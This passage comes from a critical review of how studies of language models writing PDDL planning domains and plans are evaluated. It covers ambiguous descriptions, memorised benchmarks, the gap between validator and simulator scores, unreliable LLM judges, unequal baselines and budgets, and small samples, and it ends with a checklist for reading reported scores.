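Feedback helped a lot in the new domains and not at all in the famous ones, which would be expected if the famous ones were already in the model's training data. But a different feedback method raised the Miconic score to 93%, and GPT-5-nano also improved in Blocksworld. The new domains are also harder to write. Actions in Bloxorz take five to seven parameters, compared with one or two in Blocksworld.

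### When several domains fit the text

Removing information from the description reduces the risk of tailoring, but more domains then fit the text, and researchers have usually written only one of them as the reference.

Suppose block B is on block A, block C is on the table, and the goal is to have A on C. A model is told that the hand picks up a block from the table, and it writes a domain in which the robot can lift a small tower by its bottom block. That domain allows a two-step plan in which the robot picks up A with B still on top, then stacks A on C. People often move toy blocks this way. The reference domain rejects the first step because A isn't clear, so the model fails.

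This domain differs from the faulty one at the beginning of the report, which let three blocks form a closed ring, something no sensible reading of "stack" allows. But both domains lack the same condition on picking up a block, and comparing each with the reference doesn't distinguish between them.

A model that has memorised the standard file avoids the problem, because it reproduces the standard rules without reasoning about towers. The less a description contains, the more often it allows several readings, and the more a memorised file helps. A vague description of a famous domain is therefore a poor test of inference. Vague descriptions work better for unpublished domains, but even an excellent model then has to guess which reading the researchers intended.

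Missing information also causes problems when a second model reviews the first model's work. When Tantakoun and colleagues added a reviewer based on NL2Plan's checklist, the average score for preconditions fell from 66% to 61%, and to 55% when the reviewer was the more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro. The reviewers often recommended deleting predicates that the action needed, even though the prompt asked them to infer what should be there. If a description omits a condition, a reviewer can mistake a correct inference for an unsupported addition.

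### Remedies

The simplest way to guard against tailoring is to use independent writers who don't know which method the researchers favour, and so can't word the descriptions to suit it. Hu and colleagues hired six computer science graduates to describe the Text2World domains, and accepted each description only if two experts both approved it. Their agreement was 0.82, where 1 is perfect. But the annotators worked from the PDDL files, and people who have just read a file tend to borrow its concepts. It would be safer to show the writers an animation of the domain, or let them play it as a game, without showing them the code.

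A fixed rule, such as NL2Plan's rule of only deleting from earlier texts, leaves whoever writes the description fewer choices. The flipped rule is stricter, because a program can work out from the PDDL file exactly which facts to include. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues automated the writing as well, using one standard prompt to have GPT-5 turn each PDDL file into prose, with a paragraph on the requirements of every action and another on its effects. Their models needed full rules because they were planning directly, but the same approach could produce shorter descriptions. A fixed rule prevents favouritism towards one method, but it doesn't make the text less ambiguous, and a model that writes descriptions can make mistakes.

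Testing with several paraphrases of a description shows how much a score depends on the wording. If all the problems share one text, a single phrase that happens to help or hurt the model can affect every result. Huang and Zhang's 100 natural descriptions avoid this, although it would help to know how much scores varied between them. The paraphrases should contain the same facts, so that researchers can separate the effect of style from the effect of missing information.

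Researchers can also **accept any domain that fits the description**. The benchmark in *PDDLCoder* (2026) leaves predicates out of its 23 handwritten domain descriptions so that different PDDL versions can be valid. This solves the problem of different names and groupings, but somebody still has to decide whether the text permits different rules, such as lifting towers. Models may not be reliable judges of this. When Hu and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet and human annotators look for errors in the same generated domains, their agreement was only 0.10, where 0 is chance level.

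It would be better to remove the worst ambiguities before the test. Researchers could give the description to a few people who don't know the domain and ask them about doubtful cases, such as whether the robot can lift a block with another on top. The description should include any rule they disagree about, but a rule they all agree on can stay unstated, and a model that gets it wrong has made a real mistake. This would also separate common sense from conventions that no reader could be expected to guess, such as the rule that a held block doesn't count as clear.

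### Generating several readings

In *Planning in the Dark*, Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2025) accept that a description can have several meanings, and they generate many candidate domains from it. They object to having one expert correct a generated domain, because the expert may settle on a reading that the user didn't intend. The same objection applies to a test with a single reference domain.

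The system runs several copies of a language model at a high randomness setting, and each copy writes its own version of every action. A program combines these versions into complete sets of actions, up to 10,000 of them with ten copies and four actions. A second model compares the meaning of each action with its description and discards poor matches. A planner tries the remaining sets, and the system ranks the resulting plans by how closely their actions match the text.

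They tested it on three domains chosen to be unfamiliar to language models: Minecraft, Dungeon and Libraryworld, a version of Blocksworld with books. Each domain had one detailed description in the style of Guan and colleagues, and descriptions by five business students who knew no PDDL. With ten copies of the model and no filtering, the planner could find a plan for 3,419 sets generated from the detailed descriptions and 8,039 generated from the students' descriptions.

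Huang and colleagues take the increase as evidence that vaguer text has more interpretations. Some of the differences were real alternatives, such as versions of Libraryworld that allowed only books of the same category to be stacked together, a sensible rule for a library. But the count exaggerates the variety because it multiplies together the numbers of versions of each action. In a domain with four actions, 24% more usable versions of each would produce the whole increase. A set can also yield a plan because it omits a necessary precondition, so some of the 8,039 sets were probably wrong.

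Filtering only partly solved the second problem. For the detailed descriptions, it cut the total from 31,483 combinations to 1,051 and raised the share that yielded a plan from 11% to 23%. Four planning experts then ranked plans without knowing where they came from. They generally preferred the reference plans, then the system's, then those that a language model wrote directly. The exception was Dungeon, where they liked the language model's plans best because the hero picked up a sword. The planner left the sword out because the task didn't require one.

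A fair comparison would give every method the same number of candidates, since a system that submits 100 domains is more likely to match the reference by luck. Researchers could score the first-ranked candidate and report separately whether any of the top five was equivalent to the reference.

Generating several candidates could also help detect whether a model is relying on memory. If it writes the standard rules every time it gets a one-line description of Blocksworld, but interprets an equally vague description of a new domain in many different ways, it is probably recalling Blocksworld. This comparison requires that people find the two descriptions about equally ambiguous, which could be checked with the questions about doubtful cases.

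## How plans are scored and systems compared

The result depends on the scoring rule even when the domain is well chosen and its description is neutral. When a model generates the domain, a plan can be valid under the model's rules but illegal under those of the reference domain.

### A missing precondition on the jack

In Tyreworld, the agent needs the jack in hand to raise the hub. Here is the action in simplified PDDL:

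```
(:action jack-up
  :parameters (?h)
  :precondition (and (on-ground ?h) (have jack))
  :effect (and (not (on-ground ?h)) (not (have jack))))
```

Suppose a model leaves `(have jack)` out of the precondition. Fetching the jack and putting it away are then unnecessary, so a planner that looks for short plans leaves the jack in the boot and finds a plan with 17 steps instead of 19. This plan still meets the goal's requirement that the jack be in the boot at the end.

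| Plan | In the model's domain | In the reference domain |
|---|---|---|
| 17 steps, jack stays in the boot | valid | fails at step 7, jacking up the hub |
| 19 steps, jack fetched and put away | valid | valid |

Checking the 17-step plan against the model's own domain can catch a bug in the planner but not a mistake in the domain's rules. Running the reference plan in that domain doesn't reveal the mistake either, because this half of the two-way test catches conditions the model added but not ones it left out.

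*SPAR*, a study of flying robots, ran the tests in both directions on 30 domains with nine problems each. Reference plans ran in the generated domains consistently more often than generated plans ran in the reference domains. This suggests the models left out conditions more often than they added needless ones. With the best prompting method, the planner found a plan for 95% of the problems, but the paper warns that such a plan may still be useless to a real robot.

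### Tyreworld at 100% and 45%

*LAPI(S)2* (Musumeci, Drid and colleagues, 2026) reports two scores side by side. Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes the domain and problem files, and a planner finds the plan. One score comes from VAL, which checks the plan against the model's files, and the other from a simulator, which then runs the plan under the reference rules. Each domain had 20 problems.

| Domain | Valid in the generated domain | Runs in the reference simulator |
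|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 100% | 90% |
| Barman | 100% | 90% |
| Grippers | 100% | 90% |
| Termes | 100% | 85% |
| Floortile | 100% | 75% |
| Tyreworld | 100% | 45% |
| Storage | 100% | 35% |
| Average | 100% | 73% |

All 140 plans passed when checked against the model's own rules, which made all seven domains look equally easy. In the simulator, 38 of the plans failed, including 11 of the 20 in Tyreworld.

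Some of these failures may come from translation errors rather than from the rules. The model picks its own names for actions and objects, so a language model has to translate each plan into the simulator's vocabulary, and a bad translation can spoil a correct plan. Musumeci and colleagues don't report how often this happened. *PDDLCoder* tested its own translation step on plans known to be correct, and 98.1% still worked after translation.

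The study also reports that every competing system scored 0% in the simulator, but this is hard to accept as a measure of planning. One competitor, LLM+P, receives the reference domain, and the model writes only the problem file. With worked examples, it averaged 99% under VAL. The simulator applied the same rules, so its plans must have failed for another reason, perhaps the object names or the starting state. Gemini 3.1 Pro also scored 0% when it wrote plans directly, although it solved most of the much larger Blocksworld problems that Corrêa and colleagues gave it.

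The comparison was also uneven because the 73% comes from a version of LAPI(S)2 that received error messages from the simulator and used them to correct its files, while the competitors had no such help.

### Four outcomes instead of one

*PDDLCoder* sorts results into four levels: the PDDL is invalid, the planner finds no plan, the plan fails in the reference environment, or the plan works. The test covered 106 problems in four domains. Every method used the same model, DeepSeek v4 Flash, and the same translation step.

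| Method | Invalid PDDL | No plan found | Plan fails | Plan works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDDLCoder | 0 | 2 | 9 | 95 |
| NL2Plan | 34 | 5 | 19 | 48 |
| Step-by-step prompting | – | – | 27 | 79 |

NL2Plan would score 63% instead of 45% if finding a plan counted as success. In 2024, it beat step-by-step prompting by ten tasks to two with GPT-4, but with a newer model, asking directly for the plan works much better than NL2Plan's six steps. NL2Plan's most common failure was invalid PDDL, partly because its procedure can't change an action's name once the model has chosen it.

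A success rate alone also doesn't show how badly a plan fails. According to *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?* (2025), 58.3% of language models' invalid plans broke a rule at the first action.

### Solving the task or matching the answer key

Comparing the model's files with the reference files fact by fact measures something different from testing plans, because two files can describe the same task with different facts. Suppose the instruction is to build a tower with A on B and B on C. One problem file may list just these two facts as the goal, and another may add that C is on the table. With only three blocks, C can't be anywhere else, so both files describe the same task, but the comparison counts them as different.

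Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, measured how far two kinds of score diverge. The models received the correct domain and wrote only the problem file. For the first score, a file was accepted if it parsed, fitted the domain, led to a plan that VAL approved and satisfied a second language model acting as critic. For the second score, a program checked whether the file matched the benchmark's own, ignoring differences in object names.

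In six domains with numbers or durations, 59 of GPT-5.5's 60 files passed the checks, but only four matched the reference. A mismatch can be harmless, as with the tower, or a real mistake. For example, if the instruction is to use the least fuel and the file omits that requirement, the planner still finds a plan, but it may use more fuel than necessary. The published figures don't separate harmless mismatches from mistakes, so GPT-5.5's true score is somewhere between 7% and 98%.

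The checks also rejected files that were correct. In Depot, Logistics and Satellite, 34 of GPT-4.1-mini's 60 final files matched the reference, but the checks rejected 11 of those 34 and accepted only 25 files overall. Before the model revised its files in response to the checks, 40 had matched, so the revisions broke more files than they fixed.

### Language models as judges

The critic was one weak point in that study. Rosa and colleagues checked 24 of its verdicts by hand and agreed with 13, about as many as would be expected by chance. In the other 11, the critic had accepted three unfaithful files and rejected eight faithful ones.

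La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, used GPT-5-mini to judge whether a plan in ordinary language agreed with the answer key. When it judged the same outputs three times, the success rate in meeting planning varied by 12 percentage points. In calendar scheduling, their system scored 85.3% and plain GPT-5.4 scored 82.9%, but this 2.4-point difference means little because the judge's verdicts on plain GPT-5.4 varied by 5.2 points. On Mystery Blocksworld, their system raised GPT-5.4's score from 33% to 100%, far more than the judge's inconsistency could explain.

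The answer key can be wrong too. In the key for a trip-planning task, a day of travel counts as a day in both cities, while the GPT models counted it only for the city of departure. La Malfa and colleagues also found scheduling problems with several correct answers but only one in the key. A validator avoids both problems if the task has formal rules to check against.

### Nineteen pitfalls

Katz and colleagues discuss many of these problems in a position paper they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. The paper lists 19 pitfalls in research on planning with language models, many of them familiar from earlier planning research.

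Katz and colleagues recommend that any method that can produce wrong plans include a sound validator, separate from the method's own code. Checks that researchers write for one task sometimes miss actions that aren't on the permitted list. Katz and colleagues consider language models unreliable judges of plans, and they warn against using text from language models unchecked. For example, an early version of AutoPlanBench, a benchmark that translates PDDL into English, described the action "get-pop" as getting the population of an object, when it meant fetching a soda for a film.

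They recommend comparing a system only with **baselines** that solve the same problem and offer the same guarantees. A planner that must return the shortest plan spends most of its time proving that no shorter one exists, so it will look slow next to a language model that stops at the first plan it finds. Naming the planner doesn't rule this out, because Fast Downward can be set up to find either the shortest plan or any valid plan.

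Applied strictly, this rule would forbid most comparisons between language models and classical planners, including the informative one by Corrêa and colleagues. A validator narrows the gap between the two by rejecting the model's illegal plans, so the model never returns a wrong plan, though it may still miss a solution that exists.

The paper points out that a success rate doesn't measure the quality of plans. The planning competition scores a plan by dividing the cost of the best known plan by the cost of the plan found. GPT-4's six-step solution to a Blocksworld problem that can be solved in four steps would score 0.67 instead of 1.

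For benchmarks, it recommends varied domains, problems of increasing difficulty and newly generated problems. It also warns against introducing a new method and a new dataset in the same paper, because the designers may unintentionally tailor one to the other. *PDDLCoder* and *SPAR* each introduce both.

Katz and colleagues consider contamination a critical concern because solutions to the standard problems are publicly available. They say researchers would ideally use domains and problems that no model can have seen, but the practical step they recommend is to generate new problems, which does not help with domain generation. They also doubt that renamed domains are a reliable test, since misleading names may confuse a language model for reasons unrelated to planning. They cite a text-completion probe by Hu and colleagues to support their statement that frontier models have memorised the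 PDDL. The claim goes further than the evidence, because the probe tested only GPT-4.

They also argue that harder, more realistic tests often lack a clear definition of a correct answer, or mix language understanding, tool use and planning in a single score. This is their response to the objection that contamination is inevitable and researchers should use such tests instead.

### Comparisons among classical planners

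These concerns are older than language models. In the early 2000s, Howe and Dahlman ran 13 versions of seven classical planners on about 2,000 problems for *A Critical Assessment of Benchmark Comparison in Planning*.

They asked developers which domains they had used while building their planners. Eight of the nine planner versions for which they had this information did significantly better on those domains. One solved 85% of the problems from its development domains and 26% of the others, excluding problems on which it ran out of time. Some of the gap may exist because developers start with easy problems, an explanation the study didn't test. But the gap is still a good reason to keep development domains out of a test, as Gestrin and colleagues did with Logistics.

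The choice of domains also changed the rankings. Howe and Dahlman drew five domains at random, ranked the planners by problems solved, and repeated this ten times. Only 27% of pairs of planners finished in the same order every time. With 30 domains per draw, still only 56% did. Many studies of language models use five domains or fewer.

Even the order of lines in the file affected the results. The researchers shuffled the actions and their preconditions, which leaves the logic unchanged. Every planner solved some problems in certain orders but not in others, and for the most sensitive planners this affected about 40% of problems. The same test would be worth running on language models, since they process the file as text.

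Using a computer less than half as fast made little difference to the results, and a time limit longer than 15 minutes would also have made little difference. But Howe and Dahlman counted a problem as solved whenever the planner reported success, and some of the plans they checked did not work.

### What each system receives

A comparison is hard to interpret if one system gets more information than another. Researchers usually compare a new system with a plain prompt, which favours the new system if only it receives feedback. The most valuable feedback comes from the program that does the scoring, as in LAPI(S)2, because the system can correct its files until they pass.

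Examples from the test domain give an advantage to whichever method receives them. In the LAPI(S)2 study, LLM+P solved none of the Barman problems without examples and 95% with them. Rosa and colleagues found that a single example raised the share of GPT-5.5's files matching the reference from 67% to 98% in Depot, Logistics and Satellite. Their other checks accepted every file with or without the example, so it probably taught the model the benchmark's conventions rather than how to understand the task.

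Leaving out the test domain may not be enough. *SPAR* retrieves the most similar action from its other 29 domains as an example. Its domains include Delivery, DeliveryCapacity and DeliveryPriority, so a model working on one of these can receive an action from a closely related domain. Two of the three simpler methods in the comparison got only ordinary examples, not ones retrieved by similarity.

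### Time, computing power and attempts

Short output limits favour classical planners and models that write little before answering. Debnath and colleagues allowed 2,048 tokens per answer, about a thirtieth of what Gemini 3.1 Pro could use in the study by Corrêa and colleagues. A model that reasons at length could run out of tokens before it reaches the plan.

Generous limits favour elaborate systems. PDDLCoder solved 95 problems and step-by-step prompting solved 79, but PDDLCoder used about 70 times as many input tokens and more than four times as many output tokens. Whether the 16 extra problems justify the extra tokens depends on the use. Comparisons with classical planners are harder still, because there is no obvious way to convert between half an hour on one processor and thousands of tokens from a data centre. A poster by Katz and colleagues recommends reporting time, memory, model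 calls, retries and repairs so that readers can judge for themselves.

Extra attempts help a great deal if a check can identify a correct answer. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A method that succeeds 30% of the time would reach 76% in four attempts. Evaluations usually compare a system that gets several rounds of correction with a single answer from the same model, which favours the system. La Malfa and colleagues allowed their system four rounds, and PDDLCoder can take up to 50 steps. A fairer baseline would give the plain model the same number of attempts and use the same check to choose among its answers.

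Repeated attempts improve whatever the check measures. In the domains with numbers or durations, the checks accepted 35% of GPT-4.1-mini's files before revision and 50% after, but none of the files matched the reference at either stage.

### Problem size and unsolvable problems

Language models that write plans directly compare better with planner-based systems on small problems than on large ones. In the *PDDLCoder* test, step-by-step prompting produced no working plan for problems with more than 100 objects, whereas PDDLCoder solved the largest problem. Small problems also make errors in a domain easier to miss. The simple problems in *SPAR* need only one or two actions, so a domain can pass even if most of its other actions are wrong.

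Most tests contain only solvable problems, which favours systems that always return a plan. Such tests can't show whether a system recognises an impossible task, which the models tested by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues almost never did. They also give a classical planner no credit for being able to prove that a problem has no solution.

Even on solvable problems, most scores count "no plan found" the same as a wrong plan. In the *PDDLCoder* test, the plans NL2Plan returned worked 72% of the time, close to the 75% for step-by-step prompting. NL2Plan's overall score was much lower because it returned no plan for 39 problems. PDDLCoder's plans worked 91% of the time.

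### Few tasks and few domains

LAPI(S)2's Tyreworld score of 45% means 9 of 20 problems. If the problems were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 26% to 66%. Tyreworld problems usually differ only in the number of tyres, so they probably aren't independent and the real uncertainty is probably larger.

Averaging repeated runs reduces the effect of a model's randomness, but it adds no new problems or domains. Liu and colleagues ran their test of ten domains, with ten problems each, three times and averaged the results. *PDDLCoder* ran each method once.

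A lead can also come mostly from a single domain. PDDLCoder solved 16 more problems than step-by-step prompting, and 14 of those came from Satellite. Without Satellite, PDDLCoder solved 61 of 70 problems and step-by-step prompting solved 59. On Ring and Peg, the one domain written for the study, step-by-step prompting solved 29 of 30 and PDDLCoder solved 28. Small tests tend to favour the new method, because its designers choose the domains and are more likely to publish a lucky result than an unlucky one.

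### A checklist for reading a score

- **Rules:** Did the plan have to work in the reference domain, or only in the domain the model wrote?
- **Judge:** Did a validator check the plans, or did a language model?
- **Inputs:** Did every system receive the same rules, examples and feedback? Did any of the feedback come from the scoring program?
- **Budget:** How many attempts and tokens did each system use, and did the baseline get as many?
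- **Development:** Which domains did the researchers use while adjusting their method, and did they exclude them from the test?
- **Problems:** How long are the plans, and are any of the problems unsolvable?
- **Failures:** How often did the system return a wrong plan instead of none?
- **Sample:** How many domains and problems are behind the percentage, and does the lead survive without the most favourable domain?
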